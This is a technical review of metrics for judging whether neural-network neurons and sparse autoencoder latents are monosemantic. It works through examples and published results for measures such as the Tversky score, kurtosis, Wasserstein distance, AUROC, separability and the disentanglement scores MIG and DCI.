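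Across latents, the rank correlation between the Tversky score and MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs for DINOv3, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Where the two scores disagreed, the Tversky score was sometimes better. For example, one DINOv3 latent fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, and another on islands and musical instruments. Both had an MS of about 0.3, with the first slightly higher, while their Tversky scores were 0.05 and 0.12.

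They also measured how much the images that activate a latent vary in the original model's vector space. Latents with higher Tversky scores tended to have less varied images, with correlations mostly between −0.7 and −0.94.

Both checks are weaker than they look, because the vectors came from the same model whose activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct. An SAE represents an image's vector as a sum of the directions of its active latents. If two images activate mostly the same latents, their sums will be similar, and so will their vectors, provided that the SAE is accurate. Some agreement between the Tversky score and any measure based on those vectors therefore follows from how the SAE works. Scoring CLIP's latents with DINOv3 vectors would have been a more independent comparison.

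In the last test, Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier to predict an image's class from the latents, set the *N* latents that mattered most for a class to zero, and recorded how far accuracy on that class fell. Removing a few latents should lower accuracy more if the latents are clean. The table shows the correlation between an SAE's average score and this fall in accuracy across the 18 SAEs for each model.

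| Model | Tversky, *N* = 1 | MS, *N* = 1 | Tversky, *N* = 32 | MS, *N* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The Tversky score did better than MS for CLIP, the most anisotropic encoder, but neither correlation was statistically significant for CLIP once 16 or more latents were removed. MS did better for DINOv3, and for BLIP2 when *N* was 8 or less.

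These correlations may mostly reflect sparsity. When an SAE has only 10 active latents per image, each latent carries more information about a class, so removing one does more damage. A small *K* also raises the Tversky score mechanically, because two images that both activate a latent share at least that latent. If each image has *K* active latents, their overlap is at least 1/(2*K* − 1), which is 0.053 for *K* = 10 but only 0.008 for *K* = 64. For comparison, the average score of one SAE with *K* = 32 was 0.084. Comparing SAEs with the same *K* would show whether the score predicts anything beyond sparsity.

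### How independent is it?

The Tversky score needs no encoder or labels, but it assumes that the other units in the layer are a good guide to which images are alike. Suppose the layer in the example had only two units, B and E. Every image that activates B would then have the same set, {B}. B would score a perfect 1 even though its behavior had not changed, because the layer would no longer have the units that distinguish birds from cars.

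This is a problem for a metric meant to test whether a layer's units are meaningful, because if most of them are entangled, the sets that describe the images are unreliable too. The score is more plausible for a good SAE than for native neurons, and Filus and Pokuciński propose it only for SAEs.

The measure also gives higher scores to units whose images share a context. They reason that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire along with latents for beaks and feathers, so its images will have similar sets of active latents. But a latent for the color red fires on fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, which have little else in common, so it will score badly however reliably it detects red. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 would score badly for the same reason. Conversely, a unit that responds to both snow and skis would score well despite encoding two features, because the two usually appear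 in the same photographs.

Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural images, where concepts tend to occur in a sensible context. They suggest also checking the variance of the images' vectors to catch cases where units fire together for no good reason, but this check requires an embedding, which the score itself avoids.

### Grouping inputs by what activated the neuron

Two inputs can activate a neuron equally strongly for different reasons. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, tries to recover the reasons from the neuron's weights. A neuron multiplies each entry of its input vector **h** by a weight and adds up the products. Foote stops before the addition and keeps the list of products, which he calls the neuron embedding:

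**e** = **h** ⊙ **w**

where **w** holds the neuron's weights and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

For example, suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 1, 0) and receives the input (1, 0, 1) for a bird and (0, 1, 1) for a car. Multiplying each input entry by its weight gives the neuron embeddings, (1, 0, 0) for the bird and (0, 1, 0) for the car. The entries of each embedding sum to 1, so the neuron fires equally on both. The input vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but only because of the third entry, which the neuron ignores. The neuron embeddings have a similarity of 0, which shows that the bird and the car activated the neuron through different weights.

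Foote applied this to GPT2-small, an early language model, using 10,000 pieces of text. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 examples that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation. He then merged examples into clusters as long as the distance between them (1 minus cosine similarity) was less than 0.5. The number of clusters, or the average distance between examples, measures how entangled the neuron is.

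One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters. Two of them concerned numbers of events, so the count overstates how many unrelated things the neuron responds to. Foote found that such families of related behaviors are common. Another neuron had two behaviors, one almost 50 times as common as the other, so someone who read only its top 20 examples would probably have called it clean.

Foote compared clustering neuron embeddings with the simpler method of clustering the raw input vectors. With neuron embeddings, the median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The clusters are tighter and better separated, but they may not match the neuron's real features any better. Foote says they contained fewer errors, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

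A more basic difficulty is that the result depends on the coordinates. Suppose we rotate the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees, so that the weights become (1.41, 0, 0), and rotate the inputs in the same way. The neuron's activations stay the same, but its embedding is now (1, 0, 0) for both the bird and the car, so it looks perfectly clean. We can do this to any neuron by rotating the space until all of its weight lies on one coordinate. The method therefore works only if the individual entries of the input vector carry some meaning. Foote's clusters look sensible, which suggests that in GPT2-small they do, at least to some degree.

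Foote also used the measure in training, by adding a penalty for varied neuron embeddings to an SAE for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The latents became cleaner by this measure, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and the share of latents active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. Cleaner latents usually come with sparser activity, and here activity became less sparse, so it is hard to say whether the latents really improved.

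### Rare, large activations

The cheapest measures ignore the inputs altogether and look only at how a neuron's activations are distributed. A neuron that detects one uncommon thing should be quiet most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from such extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (*a* − *ā*)⁴ / [average of (*a* − *ā*)²]²

where *a* is the activation and *ā* its average. A Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

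*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect high kurtosis from clean units. If a unit picks up many features weakly, its activation is a sum of many small contributions, which tends towards a Gaussian. A unit that picks up one sparse feature strongly will have a heavier-tailed distribution, and so higher kurtosis.

By this argument, kurtosis can separate a neuron for one feature from a neuron for many, but it can't reliably separate it from a neuron for two. If a neuron fires equally strongly on a fraction *p* of inputs and is silent on the rest, its kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3, which depends on how often the neuron fires and not on what it fires on. A neuron for one feature that appears in 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 98. If it also fires on an unrelated feature that is equally common, its kurtosis falls to 48, the same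 as that of a clean neuron for one feature that appears in 2% of inputs. A neuron for two unrelated features that each appear in 0.1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 498. Among the example neurons, A and B tie at 1.13 because they have the same activation values, and C is slightly higher at 1.31.

The evidence that kurtosis indicates interpretability is modest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compares the kurtosis of many directions with how accurately written descriptions predict their activity. It reports a correlation of 0.15 in one place and 0.24 in another, with similar figures for skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. So kurtosis accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in how interpretable the directions are.

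*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks at neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again from different random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, these neurons had very high skew and kurtosis. Their pre-activation values were usually negative but occasionally very positive. Other neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. The paper notes that one would expect this pattern from monosemantic neurons, but this does not test whether these neurons are monosemantic. The result mainly links kurtosis to neurons that networks learn reliably.

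A Gaussian distribution of activations does not prove that a neuron blends its concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) groups a neuron's activations by the concept in the text and finds that each concept has its own roughly Gaussian range, with limited overlap between ranges. Such a neuron is entangled, but the rest of the network could still use its activation to identify which concept is present.

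Kurtosis can also be computed from a neuron's weights, without running the network on any text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, calculated how much each neuron raises or lowers the score of every token in a language model's vocabulary, then took the kurtosis of these effects. It is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. Among neurons that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. But the earlier researchers had chosen these neurons partly because their effects on the vocabulary looked coherent, so their high kurtosis is not surprising.

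Avrahamy and colleagues then gathered better evidence by searching near the weights of random neurons for directions with higher kurtosis, finding up to 50 per neuron. A language model described each direction and wrote text matching the description. This text activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated text did for 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer. The figure was 33% to 49% for directions taken from SAEs and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. High kurtosis over the vocabulary therefore seems to reflect something real. The test shows that a direction describes part of what the neuron does, but it doesn't show that the direction has only one meaning.

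### The Monosemantic Scale

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, also start from the idea that clean neurons fire rarely and strongly, but they want to suppress such neurons. They suspect that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. To find the neurons during training, they needed a score that is cheap to update, and they defined the Monosemantic Scale (unrelated to MS) as

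φ(*z*) = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²

where *z* is the neuron's activation on the current input, and *z̄* and *S*² are the mean and variance of its past activations. This is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

The Scale scores a neuron on one input at a time, and there is no obvious way to turn it into a score for the whole neuron. Its average over all inputs is about 1 for every neuron, because the average squared deviation is the variance. The average of its square is the kurtosis, so the Scale, like kurtosis, depends on how rarely the neuron fires. For example, neuron A fires on half of the example images. The Scale rates it as less activated by bird 4, where its activation is 0.7 and its Scale is 0.35, than by images where it is silent, such as a plate of food, where its Scale is 0.85.

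Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, that nobody had properly validated the Scale. They tested it on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To do this, they chose the ten most monosemantic neurons for features such as Python code using sparse probing, which looks for the few neurons that best predict a labelled feature. The average Scale of these neurons was much higher on inputs with the feature than on other inputs. It was also much higher than the average for ten random neurons, even when each random neuron was judged on whichever feature suited it best.

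Sparse probing picks neurons whose activations are very different when the feature is present, and the Scale measures how different an activation is from usual, so agreement between them is close to guaranteed. The test would also miss a second meaning if it were rare. If a neuron fires on Python code and on one rare kind of poem, its average Scale over everything that isn't Python will still be low. The researchers say that their results depend heavily on which labelled features they use.

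Suppressing high-scoring activations during training reportedly improves the models slightly. For example, the accuracy of a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a set of science questions rose from 79.1% to 81.5%. But the penalty acts on any unusually large activation, so the gain could come from damping outliers in general and is weak evidence of whether the neurons were clean.

### A different meaning of "entangled"

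In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) treat a strongly non-Gaussian distribution as a sign that a neuron is "entangled", whereas under the measures described so far it counts in the neuron's favor.

They take a neuron's output before the activation function and rescale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then sort the outputs and compare each with the value at the same rank in a standard Gaussian. The average gap is the Wasserstein distance:

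*W* = ∫₀¹ |*F*⁻¹(*u*) − Φ⁻¹(*u*)| d*u*

where *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the output below which a fraction *u* of the outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(*u*) is the same for the Gaussian. Most neurons in the language models they studied were close to Gaussian. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a distance of 0.050, while one of the few unusual neurons had a distance of 0.524.

The contradiction with the work on kurtosis is mostly one of vocabulary. Sawmya and colleagues call a neuron entangled if it has to send similar inputs to different outputs. They measure this with what they call mapping difficulty:

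difficulty = average over pairs of (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| / *N*_y) / (‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖ / *N*_x)

where **x** is an input vector, *y* is the neuron's output, *N*_x is the largest distance between any two inputs, and *N*_y is the median distance between two outputs. A pair contributes a lot if its inputs are close together and its outputs are far apart. Across neurons, mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance are highly correlated, which is why they use the distance as a stand-in.

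A neuron can have a high mapping difficulty without responding to unrelated things. For instance, a neuron that tells "and" apart from "or" has to separate two very similar inputs, but it may well encode a single feature. We can check this on the example images by using the reference embedding's vectors as the neuron's inputs. Neuron A has a difficulty of 0.80 and neuron B has 0.97. B's score is higher because it fires on only two of the four birds, not because it also fires on cars. If we move B's four activations so that it fires on both cars and both plates of food, it still responds to two unrelated things, but its difficulty drops to 0.76, below A's.

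Sawmya and colleagues connect the two meanings. They argue that when a network stores many features in overlapping directions, some neurons must separate inputs that have become similar, and they believe these unusual neurons are a manifestation of polysemanticity. This may be true, but measuring mapping difficulty does not test it. In a later paper, *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish the two, describing the separation of similar inputs as complementary to the usual case of several features sharing a neuron.

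The measures from the two lines of work also pick out different neurons. Kong and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by several measures and again used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the lists. The overlap was 0.67 to 0.83 between Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty, but only 0.08 to 0.28 between Wasserstein distance and kurtosis. An overlap of 0.2 means that two lists share about a third of their neurons.

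Kurtosis and Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian can rank neurons differently because a distribution can differ from a Gaussian in more than one way. Consider a neuron that looks like a switch, outputting −1 for half of its inputs and 1 for the other half. Its Wasserstein distance is large, at 0.54, because nearly every output would have to move to match a Gaussian, but its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. A second neuron looks like a detector for one rare thing. It outputs Gaussian noise, except that on one input in a thousand the output is 10 standard deviations higher. Its kurtosis is 11, but its Wasserstein distance is only 0.04 because almost all of its outputs already fit a Gaussian.

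Kong and colleagues examined some of the high-distance neurons and found that they often make simple distinctions. In one layer of Pythia 1.4B, one neuron separates "and" from other tokens, another separates punctuation, and a third separates numerals. Many of the separated pairs had two negative outputs of different sizes, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs with the highest activations would have missed the distinction.

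Neurons with a high Wasserstein distance also matter a great deal to the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative values of the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest Wasserstein distance. Accuracy on a grammar test, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 84.4% to 55.2%. Doing the same to a random 1% left accuracy at 84.1%. Wasserstein distance is therefore useful for finding important neurons, but a neuron that picks out numerals is a better candidate for an isolated neuron than for an entangled one, in the usual sense of "entangled".

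## View two: a clean neuron detects one labelled concept and nothing else

To score a neuron against labels, a researcher must make a definite claim about what it detects, such as "this neuron detects birds", which isn't necessary when comparing it with a reference embedding or with the other neurons in its layer. The claim can fail in two ways. The neuron may fire on something that isn't a bird (a false alarm) or stay silent on a bird (a miss), and anyone with labelled inputs can count both errors.

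Labels also help with features that an embedding does not capture. For example, a curve detector will score well against the label "curve" whatever the curved object is. However, someone has to choose and apply the labels.

The basic counts come from setting a threshold and treating the neuron as firing when its activation is above it. Precision is the share of the inputs that make the neuron fire that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled inputs that make it fire:

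precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron B fires on both cars and on two of the four birds, so as a car detector it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

### Class selectivity and AUROC

Some scores avoid choosing a threshold. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience, where researchers use similar indices for biological neurons. The class selectivity index is

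selectivity = (*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

where *μ*_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*_rest is its average activation across all other classes. It is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. These limits assume that activations are never negative, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) computes the index after the activation function for image networks, where this normally holds. With averages of 0.5 and −0.3, the formula would give 4.

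Neuron A averages 0.85 on birds and 0 on everything else, so its selectivity is 1.00. Neuron B averages 0.45 on birds, 0.80 on cars and 0 on food. Its best class is cars, even though the single image that activates it most is a bird. The other two class averages have a mean of 0.225, so its selectivity is (0.80 − 0.225)/(0.80 + 0.225) = 0.56. Averaging over all the other images instead would lower its selectivity to 0.45, because there are more birds than food. Neuron C averages 0.85 on birds, 0.20 on cars and 0.10 on food, so its selectivity is 0.70.

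AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the label activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. A neuron unrelated to the label scores 0.5. Researchers use AUROC to find neurons as well as to score them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a method that selects every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 for a concept and dampens its output to suppress the concept.

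We can score a neuron as a whole by its highest AUROC for any label. For neuron B, that label is again "car". There are 12 pairs of a car image and a non-car image, and the car image activates B more in nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

| Measure, best label | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision, threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
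| Precision, threshold 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Recall is 1.00 throughout the table. Neuron C has a perfect AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, and every bird activates C more than any car or food does. If C's three weak activations rose from 0.2 to 0.69, just below its weakest response to a bird, its AUROC would still be 1.00, but its selectivity would fall to 0.24. AUROC shows whether some threshold could separate birds from everything else, but not whether the rest of the network applies one.

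### A thousand labels

Selectivity and AUROC look stricter than they are in the three example neurons, because there are only three categories. Suppose instead that a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, like ImageNet, and that a neuron fires equally strongly on every image of some classes and never on the others.

| Classes the neuron fires on | Selectivity | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
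| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.906 | 0.975 | 0.02 |

A neuron that fires on 50 unrelated classes still has a selectivity above 0.9. Both selectivity and AUROC compare the best class with an average over the other 999 classes, and firing on a few dozen of them barely changes that average. Precision falls as soon as the neuron fires on other classes, because it counts only the inputs that make the neuron fire.

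Real networks show the same pattern. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using the 721,536 images that it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units examined in its last hidden layer, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on a different measure, the share of a unit's top 60 images that belong to one class.

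That second measure can mislead too. One unit had a selectivity of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% an earlier standard required to call it a Monarch detector. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the point that best balanced hits against false alarms, most of the Monarchs exceeded it, but about 99% of the images above it showed something else.

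The last figure looks worse than it is because Monarchs made up only one image in 580. Even a unit that fired on every Monarch and on just 1% of the other images would be wrong 85% of the time it fired. Any detector for a rare class faces this problem. But false alarms are what matter when testing the claim that the unit detects Monarchs and nothing else. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than every image outside the class. The highest share for any unit in the network was 8%, again for Monarchs.

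They repeated the exercise for units that an earlier study had identified with Network Dissection. This method compares the region where a unit is active with the region that a concept occupies, using images in which people have labelled every pixel. A unit counts as a detector if the overlap exceeds 4% of the two regions' combined area. Gale and colleagues looked at the three top-scoring bus detectors from different networks, and none came close to separating buses from other images.

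It does not follow that these units are entangled. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. It could be a pattern of orange and black, for example, in which case the unit might be perfectly clean and the label simply wrong for it. Morcos and colleagues give a related caution about selectivity, which is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class. Batch normalization, a common training technique, made the units in their networks much less selective but increased the information that the units carried about the classes. (Whether selective units matter more to the network is a separate, causal question.)

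### Finding neurons in language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers studying them usually start with a concept and search for a neuron that detects it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which limits the probe to *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, this method finds the neuron that best predicts the label. They searched for over 100 features in seven Pythia models of different sizes and judged the neurons mainly by F1 on text not used to train the probe.

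Precision and recall can help a researcher correct the label. If recall is high but precision is low, the neuron fires on the concept and on much else, so it may be entangled or may represent something more general than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something more specific. In the largest model, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that fired on all of them but also on neighboring prepositions and some participles. A probe for verbs found a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, though each may still encode one feature.

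The results depend heavily on the examples without the label. If a researcher looks for a neuron for politicians by comparing politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron for politics in general would score just as well. Comparing politicians' names with random words would not distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on a compound word such as "social security" but not on either word in another phrase, and found many that were almost perfect. When they ran the same neurons on a much wider range of text, they found that the neurons also fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The original test had shown that the neurons distinguished "social security" from "social club", but it contained almost none of the other phrases that activate them.

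No single neuron reliably detected "social security", but the summed activations of three entangled neurons separated it almost perfectly from the rest of the text. A probe can also need several neurons when they aren't entangled. A network might represent living female soccer players with three clean neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. In both cases, the probe would do badly with *k* = 1 and well with *k* = 3.

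The best candidates for clean neurons were those that detect the context of a passage, such as French text, patents or code in the Go language. But the French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues believe that these neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, partly because one would first have to decide what counts as French.

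Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Its F1 was high because titles were far more common in the test data than in ordinary text. Suppose that a second neuron fires on every title token and on 1% of other tokens. Its precision is 99% if half the tokens are from titles, but only 9% if one in a thousand is. The first neuron's other activations were on section titles, so the label was too narrow and the neuron may well be clean. But a neuron that fired on paper titles and recipes could have had the same F1.

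### Distinct activation levels for different concepts

A probe for one concept treats everything else as background. Fereidouni and colleagues instead compare a neuron's activations across a whole set of concepts. They argue that counting the concepts that activate a neuron is too crude, because a neuron may respond to each of them at a different level. Their separability score takes four steps:

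1. For each of *k* concepts, estimate the distribution of the neuron's activation on inputs with that concept.
2. Average the *k* distributions to get a mixture.
3. Subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the mixture. Entropy measures how uncertain a value is, in bits, and this difference is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Divide by log₂ *k*, the largest possible value, and take the square root.

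In symbols,

*D* = √{ [*H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σᵢ *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* }

where *f*ᵢ is the distribution for concept *i*, *M* is the mixture and *H* is entropy. *D* is 0 if the neuron behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. There is one exception to the formula: a neuron that is active for only one concept gets a score of 1. The score for a layer is the average over its neurons.

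Fereidouni and colleagues scored Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and SAEs trained on it. On DBpedia, a set of short texts in 14 categories, the model's own neurons averaged 0.405. SAE latents averaged 0.621 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 in one with 65,000. The SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets and on a second language model.

Separability can increase without more neurons encoding a single concept. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 for birds, 0.5 for cars and 0 for food. Its activation distributions for the three concepts don't overlap, so it scores a perfect 1, although it responds to two unrelated things. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and write that such behavior "may still be considered monosemantic". That is a loose use of the word, because a researcher would still have to label the neuron "cars at medium strength, birds at high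 strength". Separability is still useful as a measure of how easily concepts can be told apart from a neuron's output.

Without the exception, the metric would make the opposite and equally serious error of scoring a perfect detector too low. If all concepts are equally common, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the information that the neuron's activation gives about which concept is present. When a perfect detector for one of 14 categories is silent, it gives no information about which of the other 13 is present. If silence counts as an activation of 0, the formula gives this detector only 0.31, below the average for Gemma's ordinary neurons.

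The exception raises that score to 1 only if the detector makes no mistakes. If the detector also fires on 1% of the texts in a second category, the exception no longer applies and the score drops to 0.31. A neuron that is almost perfectly clean can therefore score much worse than one that responds to each category at a different level. Leaving silent inputs out of the distributions would not help, because the detector's responses to the two categories could then look identical, which would lower the score further.

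The exception also affects the comparison with SAEs. As Fereidouni and colleagues note, the model's own neurons are active on every input, so they can never qualify. SAE latents are silent on most inputs, and a latent that fires on a single text automatically scores 1. Among SAEs of the same width, the sparser ones scored higher, but we would expect this whether their latents are cleaner or just qualify for the exception more often. It would help to know how many latents received a 1 through the exception.

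A simpler count from the same study gives some independent support for the SAEs. For each concept, the researchers took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted how many units all the concepts shared. Four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units among the model's own neurons and 18% among the latents of the smaller SAE. Separability also correlates with more selective suppression of a concept, at 0.77, so it may be a good guide for someone who wants to control a model.

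### Removing and adding units

The Feature Monosemanticity Score in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) depends on both how well one unit predicts a single concept and how much information the other units contain about it. The paper uses decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests, each checking whether one unit's activation is above a threshold. Half of the inputs have the concept, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

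The first question in the tree uses the most informative unit, and its accuracy is *a*₀. The researchers then remove that unit and train a new tree, whose first question has an accuracy of *a*₁. The local score is the drop between them, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

local = 2(*a*₀ − *a*₁)

For the global score, they return to the first tree and record its accuracy as they allow it more questions. The score is 1 minus the average gain over *a*₀, so it is 1 if further units add nothing. The final score is

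FMS = *a*₀ × (local + global) / 2

In the paper's worked example, on an SAE for Llama 3, the best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it has little effect, so the local score is 0.10, while the global score is 0.79. The paper reports a final score of 0.34.

They also trained SAEs on Llama 3 and tested them on toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. An ordinary SAE averaged 0.27, while a guided SAE, trained with a penalty that tied one latent to each labelled concept, averaged 0.52. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one guided latent. For all 26 concepts, the most informative latent in the guided SAE was the one assigned to that concept in training, so the guidance worked. But the ordinary SAE may be an unusually weak baseline, because it had 2,048 latents active at a time, while the Gemma SAEs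 that Fereidouni and colleagues tested had between 93 and 285.

The three components of the score are more informative than the total. If no unit carries any information about the concept, *a*₀ is 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because adding units doesn't help. The total is then 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary SAE's 0.27, even though the SAE's best latents had an average accuracy of 0.70.

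The score can also be wrong about individual units. Two identical, perfect bird detectors would each score only 0.5, because if one were removed, the other would still detect birds. And if the inputs without cars were all pictures of food, neuron B would be a perfect car detector. If no other unit in the layer detected cars, neuron B would score 1, even though it also fires on birds. The score therefore measures whether only one unit detects a concept. It tests whether that unit responds to anything else only to the extent that the inputs without the concept include the unit's other triggers.

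Härle and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how broad the concept is. Their guided latent for toxicity scored only 0.37. They suggest that toxicity combines narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity, and that labelling these separately might raise the score.

### One neuron per factor or one factor per neuron

These two questions are older than SAEs. Disentanglement researchers try to train networks in which each unit represents one factor of variation, such as an object's size or color. They mostly use synthetic images, which they generate from a known set of factors.

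The mutual information gap, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, asks whether each factor has its own unit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, the metric takes the two units with the most information about it, subtracts the second amount from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy:

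gap for factor *k* = [*I*(best unit; *v*ₖ) − *I*(second-best unit; *v*ₖ)] / *H*(*v*ₖ)

The final score is the average over factors. Subtracting the second-best unit's information penalizes representations in which several units share a factor, including those where the factors are rotated away from the units. Härle and colleagues' local score uses the same idea with accuracy instead of information.

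DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, measures both whether each unit serves one factor and whether each factor needs only one unit. As *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) explains, DCI first trains a probe to predict the factors and records how important each unit is for each factor, in a table with a row per unit and a column per factor. Disentanglement is high when each row is concentrated on one factor, and completeness is high when each column is concentrated on one unit. Entropy measures the concentration in both cases. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

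Two small networks show why the direction matters. Both receive images of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles, in equal numbers. In the first network, one neuron outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four kinds of image, and the other outputs noise. The second network has two identical neurons for color and one for shape.

| Measure | One neuron for both factors | Two neurons for color, one for shape |
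|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DCI completeness | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first network has a perfect mutual information gap because one neuron carries all the information about each factor and the other carries none. But the same neuron encodes both factors, so it is as entangled as a neuron can be. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that training on simple data can push all the factors into one unit and produce a large gap. In the second network, every neuron encodes exactly one factor, yet the gap is only 0.50 because two neurons encode color.

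DCI disentanglement is better than the mutual information gap for judging whether a neuron is clean, and each row of the table gives a score for one neuron. A high mutual information gap instead supports the claim that a researcher needs to look at only one neuron to read off a factor.

### Information spread over two neurons

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each fire on a random half of a set of images, and an image contains a bird whenever exactly one of them fires. This relationship is called exclusive or (XOR).

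| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | no |
| silent | fires | yes |
| fires | silent | yes |
| fires | fires | no |

The chance of a bird is one half whether or not neuron 1 fires, and the same is true of neuron 2. Each neuron has an AUROC of 0.5 for birds and no mutual information with them, but together they identify every bird.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, use XOR to show that most metrics miss information that neurons encode only jointly. If the XOR of neurons 1 and 2 encodes birds and a third neuron is a perfect bird detector, the mutual information gap for birds is 1, which suggests that no other neuron carries information about them. The Feature Monosemanticity Score is also 1, because no single remaining unit does better than chance once the bird detector is removed. The bird detector may still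 be clean, but neurons 1 and 2 together also represent birds. A researcher who checked those two neurons one at a time would never connect them with birds.

Mahon and colleagues propose two tests. Both start by matching each factor to a different neuron, which prevents a single neuron from counting as the match for every factor. The first test measures how accurately the matched neuron alone predicts the factor. The second, neuron knockout, removes that neuron, trains a small neural network to predict the factor from the rest, and measures how far accuracy falls compared with using every neuron. Because this network can learn relationships such as XOR, it can find information that pairwise comparisons miss.

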